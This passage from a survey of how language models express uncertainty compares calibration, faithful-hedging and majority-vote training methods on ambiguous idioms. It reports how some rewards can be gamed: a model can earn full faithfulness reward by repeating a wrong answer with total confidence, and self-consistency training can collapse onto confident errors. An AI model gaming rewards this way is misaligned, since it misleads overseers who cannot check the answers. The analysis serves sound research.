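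In 2023, GPT-4 produced a correct set of readings for 32% of the ambiguous examples, compared with 89.7% for the linguists' versions under a similar check. *Trick or Neat* (2025) found that most of the models it tested struggled to identify ambiguity, and some tended to answer yes whether or not a sentence was ambiguous. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) tested open-weight models on 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences. The models missed real alternative readings and gave far-fetched ones when asked to explain an ambiguity. These results predate the strongest current models, but they show why a reward for listing readings also needs a penalty for inventing them.

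### Idioms with a literal and a figurative reading

*Poser un lapin* has counterparts in English. *That was the last straw, we need more* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) collects 512 English idioms that also make sense literally. Each comes with an ambiguous fragment, a sentence that uses the idiom figuratively and one that uses it literally. For example, a volunteer can get "a foot in the door" at a company, or someone can get a foot in the door to stop it from closing. GPT-4 drafted the sentences and human annotators checked them. Both annotators agreed with the intended reading for 82.9% of the examples, so a little context is usually enough to show which reading is meant.

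Without that context, either translation of a fragment is correct. Lee and colleagues had native speakers judge Chinese, Korean, Hebrew and Yoruba translations of 50 fragments. The 2023 version of ChatGPT chose the figurative meaning 62% of the time in Chinese but only 6% in Yoruba. Dedicated translation systems chose it 4–20% of the time and mostly kept to the literal meaning even when the context supported the figurative one. ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 adapted to the context much more often, though less so in languages with less training data.

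Ambiguity does not easily explain the drop from 62% to 6%, because the English fragments were the same for each language. The drop more likely reflects what ChatGPT could express in Yoruba. A developer who used these percentages as the weights of the two readings would mistake the model's weakness in Yoruba for a fact about English idioms.

One way to tell ambiguity from ignorance is to put the phrase in two contexts, each of which makes a different meaning clear. If a model has learned both meanings of *poser un lapin*, its probabilities should shift from 70/30 to nearly 100/0 when the sentence mentions a restaurant booking, and to nearly 0/100 when it mentions a hutch. If the model only guessed the 70/30 split, there is no reason to expect its probabilities to shift by the right amount. An English-only overseer could ask for such contexts, but would still need a French speaker to confirm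 that each one settles the meaning.

### Why one distribution cannot show the difference

A probability for each reading, on its own, does not reveal whether the model is ignorant. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, make this precise. Let p* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's. The model's average log loss splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

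The entropy H(p*) measures ambiguity, or how spread out the true answers are. The divergence KL(p*‖p) measures the model's ignorance, or how far its forecast is from the true distribution. In the 7-to-3 example, the entropy is 0.61, and a model that forecasts (0.5, 0.5) adds a divergence of 0.08.

If a question has one right answer, the true distribution over answers has zero entropy, and any spread in the model's probabilities p is a sign of ignorance. If the question may have several right answers, the spread could reflect either ignorance or ambiguity. For any p, the true distribution might equal p, in which case the model has nothing left to learn, or it might lie entirely on the option that the model considers least likely. No formula that uses only p can distinguish these cases.

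Tomov and colleagues tested existing methods by how often each gave the higher uncertainty to whichever of two questions the model had less knowledge about, where 0.5 is chance. One widely used method samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Across six models, it scored 0.73–0.91 on trivia questions with a single answer, but 0.52–0.59 on one set of questions with several answers and 0.57–0.67 on another. Another method, which measures disagreement between three different models, scored at least 0.85 on the single-answer questions but only about 0.5 and 0.6 on the same two sets.

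The size of this drop depends on how they defined the true probabilities, p*, which they estimated from how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?", they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, giving probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. By this standard, a model that always answers "Elsa" counts as lacking some knowledge, although its answer is correct and it may have learned both names. The mathematical argument does not depend on this choice, but the near-chance scores might change if p* were based on readers' judgments.

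Measuring variation between answers can also miss ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often settle on one arbitrary reading of an unclear question and answer it consistently, so they appear confident. With some models, asking them to state their confidence revealed the problem better.

Nahum and colleagues measure ambiguity from the possible readings of a question rather than from its answers. Their method asks a model for different ways to clarify the question, merges the ones that mean the same thing, and calculates how evenly the rest are spread. For "When did the series *The Office* end?", the readings include the British and the American series. If the model knows only the American date and gives it for both, the answers agree and hide the ambiguity, but the list of readings still shows it. On three datasets, the method slightly raised the average AUROC for detecting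 ambiguous inputs, from 60.85% to 63.34%, where 50% is chance, and it needed far less computation. It can miss the ambiguity of a foreign idiom, because a model that has never learned the figurative meaning of *poser un lapin* won't include it in the list.

A reward can avoid this problem by scoring forecasts for two readers at once. Suppose one model predicts that readers split evenly over a phrase, while another predicts that they all agree but gives each reading a 50% chance of being the shared one. For one reader, both models forecast (0.5, 0.5) and get the same score. For two readers, the first model gives a 50% chance that they disagree, and the second gives 0%. If readers do split evenly, the Brier loss over the three outcomes (both figurative, both literal, one of each) averages 0.625 for the first model and 1.00 for the second. Tomov and colleagues mention earlier work that trains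 models on joint distributions for this purpose. To use such a reward, the developer needs two independent readers for each phrase.

### Reinforcement learning for several answers

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trains models to give several answers in one response. It rewards a model for finding as many of the accepted answers as possible when a question has several, and penalizes extra answers when it has only one. The accepted answers can come from annotators who disagreed, so nobody has to write out the readings. The developer still has to know which questions are ambiguous to apply the right reward.

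Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR, the reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. Their model gives a fixed number of different answers, usually three, each with its own confidence, and earns

reward = number of right answers − average of (confidence − correctness)²

The best strategy is to list the answers most likely to be right and give the probability that each is right. Puri and colleagues compared this with sampling three separate responses from ordinary RLCR. They used medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, and a version of HotpotQA in which each question has one right answer but one or both of the relevant paragraphs are missing.

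| Task and training | Right answers per set of three | Accuracy of top answer | Calibration error of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, one answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis, three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA, one answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |

Training the model to give three answers produced more correct ones on both tasks, but it made the top answer less accurate on the medical cases. On HotpotQA, it made the top answer's calibration much worse. Puri and colleagues traced this to a tendency for the three confidences to add up to 1, even though fewer than 30% of the sets contained the right answer. Dividing all of the confidence among the listed answers leaves none for the possibility that all three are wrong, which in effect treats ignorance as ambiguity. The reward penalizes this tendency, but training did not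 remove it. An explicit "none of these" option might help, though the researchers did not test one.

This reward also doesn't teach the model how readers divide between the two readings. It marks each answer as right or wrong separately, so if the developer accepts both readings of *il a posé un lapin*, the model should learn to state nearly 100% for each, which is the share of people who would accept that reading. Learning the 70/30 split would require the random-reader reward.

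*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) has the model spread its probability over all the options of a multiple-choice question. Compared with training on a single confidence value, this lowered the calibration error of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two of three tests and raised it on the third. On the hardest test, where the model got 13% right, the calibration error was still 0.49. An open-ended question about an idiom is harder still, because it comes with no list of options.

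### Saying less when less is known

A model that doesn't know a phrase well can also lower the risk of error by being less specific. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) turns this into a procedure with a statistical guarantee. The procedure samples 100 answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. It then starts from the largest group and adds the groups closest in meaning to form larger and larger sets. For each set, a language model writes a claim that should be true if any answer in the set is right and false otherwise.

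Suppose 100 answers about *poser un lapin* include 55 for "to stand someone up", 20 for "to cancel on someone at the last minute", 15 for "to play a trick on someone" and 10 for "to put down a rabbit". The first group supports a specific claim. The first two together support "to let down someone who was expecting you", and the first three support "to treat someone badly". A claim that covers all 100 could be little more than "it is something a person does".

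To choose a coverage level, the developer runs the procedure on questions with reference answers and measures how often the claims are false at each level. The developer then uses a statistical test to find levels where the error rate is very likely to stay below a chosen limit. If 70% coverage passes the test, the model gives the claim for the first two groups, which cover 75 answers. The guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, so it does not give the probability that any particular claim is true.

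Jiang and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on SimpleQA. When asked where Pepi Litman, a Yiddish vaudeville singer, was born, the model answered "Kiev", which is wrong. At a higher level of coverage, the answer became "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", which is true. With vague enough claims, the small model made true statements more often than GPT-4o, which got 38.2% of the questions right when it had to be specific. This comparison favors the small model because vague claims are easier to get right, and a separate measure of how informative the claims were fell steadily as coverage rose. Still, this method let the model answer every question, and it worked much better than having the same model decline to answer when it was unsure.

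This approach works best when the candidate meanings have something in common. Cancelling on someone and standing them up both let a person down, so a claim that covers both is still useful. A claim that covers both a missed appointment and a real rabbit on a table gives almost no information, because the two share so little. The model should therefore usually list the meanings of an ambiguous phrase, but a broader claim is often better when it only half knows the phrase. The procedure can't choose between a list and a broader claim by itself, because it starts from the spread of the model's answers, which can come from ambiguity, ignorance or both. It also needs reference answers to set the level of coverage.

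### Is a panel of readers just another reference?

A panel of readers is itself a kind of reference answer, so scoring against one still requires people who understand the language. A developer can recruit ten French speakers, but nobody understands sperm whale calls well enough to sit on a panel. Where readers are available, a panel lets the model earn the best score by reporting that they differ, whereas a single accepted translation forces it to commit to one reading.

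A panel's answers also depend on who its members are. Ten present-day French speakers might all read *lapin* in a novel from the 1890s as a missed appointment, although the author may have meant an unpaid bill. The model would then score best by leaving out the older meaning, even if it had good evidence for that meaning. Careless answers cause a smaller error. If one reader in ten chose between two readings at random, a true 70/30 split would look like 68/32.

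The number of readers matters more for evaluation than for training. With ten readers, an estimate of a 70% share has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and with 100 readers the error is still nearly 5 points. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that few datasets have as many judgments per item as ChaosNLI, and that it can be hard to tell real disagreement from noise.

When no readers are available, a developer can't replace them with many answers from the model itself, because those answers show only how the model divides its guesses. If seven of ten sampled answers say that *poser un lapin* means to stand someone up, French readers might still all agree on the meaning.

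## Using the model's agreement with itself as the target

An overseer who reads only English can't tell which explanation of *poser un lapin* is right, but can ask the model the same question many times and see whether its answers agree. Researchers call this agreement self-consistency. The overseer can measure it without a reference answer or any knowledge of French, because it only requires comparing the English explanations.

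Developers have used self-consistency in two ways. Some train the model to state a confidence that matches how often it would repeat an answer, which is meant to change only how the model words its answers. Others reward the model for giving answers that agree with the majority of its sampled answers, and this changes the answers it gives.

### Measuring whether the wording matches the answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use the following definition of a model's confidence in a claim:

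confidence = 1 − share of resampled answers that contradict the claim

If the overseer samples ten more answers and four of them contradict "to stand someone up", the model's confidence in that explanation is 0.6. An answer such as "to miss a date without warning" counts as support, because it differs only in wording. Vague claims get high confidence under this definition. Other answers are unlikely to contradict "It is a French expression", so its confidence would be 1.

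The second quantity is decisiveness, or how sure a sentence sounds to a reader, on the same scale from 0 to 1. Eikema and colleagues take the values from studies of how people interpret words like "likely". A plain statement has a decisiveness of about 1, and one with "possibly" has about 0.5. Faithful calibration is the match between decisiveness and confidence:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

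The average is over the claims in an answer. Suppose a model writes, without hedging, that *poser un lapin* is an informal French expression and that it means to stand someone up. If the model's confidence is 1 in the first claim and 0.6 in the second, the gaps are 0 and 0.4, and the faithfulness of the answer is 0.8.

To score a whole dataset, the researchers sort the answers into ten bands by confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and average the ten results to get the conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG). Because each band counts equally, a model can't score well just by sounding certain on a dataset where it is usually confident.

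A perfect match gives a cMFG of 1. Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, because its faithfulness in each band equals its confidence, and the ten bands average 0.5. However, a model that always said "possibly" would be off by only 0.25 on average, which gives a cMFG of 0.75 even though its wording is also unrelated to its confidence. A high cMFG is therefore convincing only if the wording also varies with the confidence.

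### Teaching a model to hedge by its own disagreement

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, or FUT, is Eikema and colleagues' method for improving this match. It builds a set of hedged answers from the model's own output and then trains the model to imitate them:

1. Sample an answer to a question.
2. Split it into separate claims.
3. Compare each claim with the other sampled answers and calculate the model's confidence in it.
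4. Add the hedge that matches this confidence.
5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a dataset of factual questions that are often about obscure people and works. Nearly all the answers contained a single claim, so they skipped the second step. The hedges came from this table:

| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | Impossible |
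| 0.1–0.2 | Almost impossible |
| 0.2–0.3 | Unlikely |
| 0.3–0.4 | Somewhat doubtful |
| 0.4–0.55 | Possible |
| 0.55–0.7 | Likely |
| 0.7–0.8 | Quite likely |
| 0.8–0.9 | Very likely |
| 0.9–1 | Certain |

Suppose a model gives ten answers about the meaning of *poser un lapin*, with six for "to stand someone up", three for "to play a trick on someone" and one for "to put down a rabbit". The confidence of each answer is the share of the other nine that agree with it. Each of the six agrees with five others, so its confidence is 0.56 and its hedge is "likely". The three answers about a trick each get 0.22 and "unlikely", and the answer about a rabbit gets 0 and "impossible".

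All ten answers go into the training set with their hedges, so the model learns to give each explanation about as often as before, but with different wording. Eikema and colleagues want to change only how the model communicates its beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. When they compared answers from before and after training, the mix of meanings had changed little.

The experiments used either another language model to weave the hedge into the sentence or a template to add it at the end ("It is likely."). The table shows results for OLMo2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on PopQA and two other sets of factual questions. NQ stands for Natural Questions.

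| Version | cMFG, PopQA | cMFG, NQ | cMFG, TriviaQA | Accuracy, PopQA | Accuracy, NQ | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Original, asked to hedge | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| FUT, hedge woven in | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| FUT, hedge at the end | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

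The original model sounded certain almost all the time, and asking it to hedge helped only slightly. FUT raised its cMFG on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78, and cMFG also improved on the two datasets not used in training. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points compared with the original model. The choice of hedges made little difference, since a different list gave a cMFG of 0.80. A version that predicted a number instead of using hedges scored 0.81.

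The model trained with FUT varied how much it hedged, although its cMFG of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a model could get by always saying "possibly". It used "possible" in only about 7% of its answers on PopQA. It called Woody Allen "very likely" to be the director of *Anything Else*, but called its answer about a more obscure film "unlikely".

The hedges at the bottom of the scale are harder to defend. When the hedge was written into the answer, the model called 34% of its own PopQA answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". These answers had low confidence because the model gave different answers each time, which usually means that it was guessing. But a reader would take "It is impossible that *poser un lapin* means to put down a rabbit" to mean that the model has evidence against this meaning. "This is only a guess" would be more honest. The accuracy figures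 don't reflect this problem because the test counted any answer containing the right name as correct, even if the model had called that name impossible.

FUT needs no correctness labels, but it needs a second model to judge whether two answers contradict each other. If the question is about a French idiom, both answers would be in English, so the overseer, who knows only English, could check these judgments.

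### Rewarding faithful confidence directly

A developer can also try to improve the match without any training. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) had one language model write prompts instructing another to reflect on its confidence and express it in words. These prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over answers produced by simply asking for hedges. The study also found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy could make faithfulness worse. A model that learns to say "60% sure" because it is right 60% of the time may say so even about answers it would repeat every time.

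*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) makes faithfulness part of the reward. In its method, RLMF, the model writes a number from 0 to 1 after each sentence. The training procedure estimates the model's confidence in the sentence by repeated sampling and compares that estimate with the number. A second model can later turn the numbers into hedges that suit the reader.

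RLMF also asks the model to judge its own performance. After each answer, the model predicts how faithful its stated confidences were. The procedure then calculates

Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − measured faithfulness)²

where measured faithfulness is the share of sentences whose stated confidence came within 0.1 of the estimate. Suppose the model explains *poser un lapin* in four sentences and three of them pass, so the measured faithfulness is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.95, Z is 0.96. If it predicted 0.05, Z is 0.51.

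Z then affects how strongly training reinforces the answer. Let f be the part of the reward for faithfulness and o the rest of the reward. For each answer in a group of answers to the same question, the advantage is

(o − group mean of o) + (f − group mean of f) × (1 + Z)

if the answer's faithfulness is above average. If it is not, the procedure leaves out the factor 1 + Z. With an f that is 0.2 above the mean, the answer about the rabbit idiom gains 0.39 from the faithfulness part if the model judged itself well and 0.30 if it judged itself badly, compared with 0.20 in ordinary reinforcement learning.

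The table compares the methods on two open 8-billion-parameter models, with results averaged over ten datasets. The faithfulness score is a refined version of cMFG. The original gives an arbitrary score to confidence bands that contain no answers, so a perfectly faithful model whose confidence always lay between 0.6 and 1 would score only 0.7 if each empty band counted as 0.5. The Brier loss compares the model's self-consistency with whether its answers were right, and lower is better.

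| Method | Llama 3.1: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier loss | Qwen3: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 | 28% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 51% | 0.29 |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.29 | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Same training without Z | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

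RLMF made both models more faithful than any other method. They were also more faithful than the much larger GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), even when those were given a MetaFaith-style prompt. The self-judgment made a large difference for Qwen3, which became slightly less faithful than the original model when trained without it. However, the factor 1 + Z also gives more weight to faithfulness in general, so this comparison alone does not show how much of the gain came from better self-judgment.

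For Llama, RLMF improved faithfulness over the version without Z, so the model's stated confidence better predicted whether it would repeat an answer. But the Brier loss rose from 0.20 to 0.26, meaning that its tendency to repeat an answer became a worse predictor of whether the answer was true. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues regard some tradeoff between the two measures as inherent.

The RLMF paper emphasizes that the method generalized to all ten datasets after reinforcement learning on PopQA alone. Before that stage, however, each model learned the answer format from 200 examples from each of the ten evaluation tasks, and these examples included confidences estimated by repeated sampling. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how well the method would work on an entirely new task, such as explaining idioms.

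### Which of these methods need correct answers

RLMF needs reference answers for two terms in its reward, one for correctness and one for how well confidence matches correctness. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues found that every term in the reward was important.

Without the correctness term, a model can earn a perfect faithfulness reward by becoming more repetitive, because reinforcement learning can change its answers as well as its stated confidence. A model that always mistranslated *poser un lapin* as "to put down a rabbit" and always stated 100% confidence would earn the full reward. FUT largely avoids this problem because it calculates the hedges from a fixed set of answers and trains the model to keep giving those answers in the same proportions.

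The method in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) needs labels for a different reason. It samples several answers to a question and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the entropy, or spread, of the answers from the similarities between their embeddings. The entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and about 0.69 if they divide evenly between two unrelated meanings. The 6–3–1 split over *poser un lapin* would give about 0.90 if the three meanings counted as unrelated.

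An entropy of 0.90 is not a probability of being wrong, so the researchers convert it with a formula called Platt scaling:

probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^−(A × entropy + B))

A and B are chosen to fit a set of questions whose answers can be checked. The model is then trained with reinforcement learning to state the resulting probability for a fixed answer, with a reward that falls as the stated probability moves away from this target.

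The entropy method cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average gap between confidence and accuracy on two sets of factual questions from 42% to 7%. Training with a Brier reward on correctness labels reduced it only to 16%. On grade-school mathematics, which neither version had trained on, the gap was 3% for the entropy method and 33% for the Brier reward. The two did about equally well at telling right answers from wrong ones. The entropy method may produce better calibration because it gives the model a graded target for each question, whereas a correctness label is either 0 or 1.

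But each question has a single entropy, so every answer to it gets the same target. A model that answered "to put down a rabbit" would learn to state the same confidence as if it had given the more common answer, "to stand someone up".

| Method | Source of the target | Correctness labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| MetaFaith | None; a prompt asks the model to reflect | No |
| FUT | Agreement between sampled answers | No |
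| RLMF | Agreement, with further rewards for correctness | Yes, throughout training |
| Entropy method | Spread of sampled answers, converted to a probability | Yes, to choose A and B |

The entropy method uses its labels to set only two numbers, A and B. A developer could fit them on French idioms from a dictionary and apply them to Klingon, but this would work only if the same spread of answers meant the same risk of error in both languages.

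### Do a model's hedges have stable meanings?

A model might use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when its answers agreed 80% of the time, an overseer could learn this and read "perhaps" as 80%. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this idea on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences containing it.

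Within one dataset, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. Averages from one dataset predicted confidence in another less accurately, with a typical error of 0.12 to 0.29. An overseer who worked out what a model means by "perhaps" on trivia questions could therefore badly misjudge the model's confidence when reading the same word in an explanation of an idiom.

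The hedges also differed little in average confidence, with a standard deviation within each dataset of at most 29% of the mean. For most models, the hedges seemed to rank in a similar order across datasets, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen model they tested, and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

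For most of the models, a missing hedge was a more reliable signal than the choice between "perhaps" and "probably". This favors methods that fix the meaning of each hedge in advance, as FUT does with its table, or that have the model output a number first.

### Rewarding the answer for agreeing

Test-time reinforcement learning aims to remove the model's disagreement with itself, whereas the methods so far aim to describe it. *TTRL* (2025) introduced the best-known version, which trains a model on the same questions it has to answer, without their correct answers. The model answers each question many times, and a majority vote picks the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.

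If a model explains *poser un lapin* ten times and six of the explanations are "to stand someone up", those six get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0. Training makes the majority explanation more common, and the procedure repeats with new samples. *TTRL* reports that this worked nearly as well as training on the same questions with correct answers. The trained model could also do better than a majority vote by the original model, presumably because what it learned on some questions improved its votes on others.

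*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, a method that replaces the vote with self-certainty as the only reward. Self-certainty is higher when the model's probabilities for each next word are concentrated on a few options. On mathematics, Intuitor matched a standard method that uses correct answers, and it sometimes did better on other tasks, such as writing code.

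Internal Coherence Maximization, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), looks for agreement between answers to different questions. In the large-scale version, the model first labels a whole dataset, and the procedure corrects labels that contradict each other. It then divides the dataset into parts, trains the model on all but one, and has it relabel the one left out. After several rounds, the model should be able to predict each label from the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) notes that this and similar methods have matched training on correct labels, and argues that they work because the pretrained model already favors labels that fit together in ways it has seen in a huge amount of text.

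However, coherence may be a poor guide to the meanings of idioms. A model that translates every French idiom word for word would produce a very coherent set of translations. From "to put down a rabbit" and "to have a cat in the throat" (*avoir un chat dans la gorge*, which means to have a frog in one's throat), it could easily predict that the next translation should be literal too. The true meanings are harder to predict from one another, because a learner has to pick up most of them one by one.

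### Why voting can raise accuracy and destroy the warning

Training on majority votes can raise a model's accuracy. Suppose a model faces 100 idioms. On 70 of them, it gives the right explanation 70% of the time. On the other 30, it gives one particular wrong explanation 50% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 58%. If training makes the model always give its most common explanation for each idiom, it will be right on the first 70 and wrong on the other 30, so its accuracy will rise to 70%.

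Before this training, the model's most common answer to a question came up 70% of the time when it was right and 50% of the time when it was wrong, so an overseer could have treated lower agreement as a warning. After training, the model gives the same answer to a question every time, so a method like FUT would label all 100 explanations "certain", including the 30 wrong ones.

The change can be quick. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer. An answer that starts at 60% reaches 75% after one round, then 86%, 92% and 96%. The model's answers have become more alike, but it has learned nothing new about the phrase, and the same happens whether the majority answer is right or wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the main way that training on votes fails, since a popular wrong answer earns rewards and its share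 of the vote grows each round. A majority vote is a proxy label like those discussed earlier, but here the model's mistakes also produce the labels for its next round of training.

### Collapse in longer training

Several studies have found that rewards of this kind help at first and then do harm. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) examined methods that use only the model's own output as a reward and found "early success, later collapse". It attributes both stages to the way training sharpens the model's initial preferences. Training on small datasets could avoid collapse, so the study recommends training on the particular questions at hand as a safer use of these methods. It also found that training on incorrect majority votes could still improve reasoning. That may be because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem can contain useful steps, but a wrong explanation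 of an idiom offers little that helps with the next idiom.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why larger datasets can make collapse worse. With N training questions, the model's preference on any one question strengthens at a rate proportional to 1/N, while a habit that affects all the questions strengthens at a rate that does not depend on N. As the dataset grows, a shared habit can therefore take over before the model has settled on an answer to each question. In the paper's experiments, removing the shared component prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse again. Adding data can stop causing collapse if sharpening on one question also carries over to others.

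With idioms, the shared habit could be translating word for word or answering every question the same way. A model that called every phrase "an informal French expression" would always agree with its own majority answer and earn the full reward.

Self-certainty rewards have a similar problem. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues note that earlier methods based on internal feedback can improve a model at first and then degrade it, and that they bring limited gains to models already trained to follow instructions. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines whether rewarding average self-certainty gives lasting gains, and replaces the average with comparisons between answers at different levels of certainty. It reports better results than earlier methods, but the rewards still come entirely from the model's own probabilities.

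Other proposed repairs use the vote more cautiously. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when no answer has a clear lead. Its method accepts a majority answer as correct only under strict conditions, and also trains the model to avoid some answers that the method labels as wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that voting discards everything except the winning answer, and that the most frequent answer may reflect a systematic error.

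*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how much the label depends on which answers the model happens to sample. If a model prefers one of two explanations 60% of the time, ten samples will give a majority for the other one about 17% of the time. If it prefers one 90% of the time, the other wins a majority fewer than two times in 10,000. Being more cautious when the vote is unreliable prevents some of these chance errors. It can't catch an error that the model makes nearly every time, because the vote then reliably gives the same wrong answer. *Tool Verification* can help with such errors when an outside tool can check the answer. For an idiom, the obvious tool is a dictionary, which amounts to a reference answer.

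### A consistent mistake, and what honesty requires

Suppose a model reads *poser un lapin* literally in nine of ten samples and gives the correct meaning in the tenth. A faithful model should state about 90% confidence in "to put down a rabbit", which FUT's table would express as "very likely". The faithfulness score would be nearly perfect, but the English reader would get the wrong meaning. Training on majority votes would make this worse by pushing the model's confidence in the literal reading towards 100%.

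The model might have the knowledge it needs to avoid this mistake. It could correctly predict that a person to whom someone *a posé un lapin* will be annoyed and eat alone, yet still translate the phrase word for word when asked what it means. Asking the same question ten times would not elicit this knowledge. Comparing the model's answers with those of other models might reveal the error, unless the other models make it too.

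Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, accept that faithful models will sometimes make confident errors, or "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can correct. In their view, faithfulness is a form of honesty. Unlike accuracy, it requires a model's words to match its internal state rather than the world. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. They compare such a model to a doctor who earns patients' trust by distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, without being expected to know everything.

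The argument for faithfulness is partly practical. Existing measures of a model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones imperfectly, usually with an AUROC of 0.70–0.85 on factual questions. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model that declined to answer when unsure had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. If it hedged instead, readers would still get those answers. Faithfulness is also easier to aim for without reference answers, because a developer can estimate the target by sampling from the model.

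This is a good argument for making faithfulness one requirement, but it doesn't make faithful confidence a substitute for calibration. The overseer wants to know what *poser un lapin* means, and the model's consistency is useful only as evidence about that. Researchers can check how good this evidence is on the factual questions that Yona and colleagues discuss, and there it is somewhat informative. It could be much less informative for idioms, where a literal reading can lead the model to the same mistake every time. Without reference answers, the developer can't measure how much less.

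Agreement between samples also may not measure what the model believes, because it depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random each answer is. If a model chooses among three explanations in a single step with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, those probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2% at a temperature of 0.5. The model's knowledge is the same, but its "faithful" confidence in the first explanation has risen by 18 points. A developer therefore has to justify the choice of temperature. The most natural justification is that confidence at that temperature matches accuracy, but checking this requires labels.

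Training also affects agreement. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that models have well-calibrated uncertainty after learning to predict text, and that later training to make them helpful and safe damages it by concentrating their answers on a few favorites. They list preserving the original signal as an open problem. For a developer who wants to use both kinds of method, this suggests measuring agreement before any training on majority votes and saving the result. If the model gave "to stand someone up" in six of ten answers at the start, 60% is a better guide to its evidence for that answer than the 96% it reaches after four rounds of training that rewards agreement.

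## Peer prediction: rewarding an answer for helping to predict other answers

If a model always misreads an idiom, other models' answers might reveal the mistake. But if each model is rewarded for agreeing with the rest, a model that interprets the idiom correctly and predicts that the others won't would score higher by giving the common wrong answer. Peer prediction is a family of scoring methods that try to remove this incentive. Most of them score an answer by how much it helps to predict others' answers.

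### From product reviews to the Bayesian Truth Serum

Economists first developed the idea for human reviewers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, consider a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if the product is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. After a bad experience, a buyer should still think the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one. If a website paid buyers for agreeing with each other, this buyer would expect to earn more by reporting a good experience.

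Under their method, the website instead calculates what each report implies about the next one. A bad report implies a 54% chance that the next report will be good, and a good report implies a 71% chance. The website then scores this forecast against the next buyer's actual report, using a proper scoring rule. With the log score, a buyer who had a bad experience and admits it earns on average

0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69

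A buyer who had a bad experience but claims a good one earns

0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75

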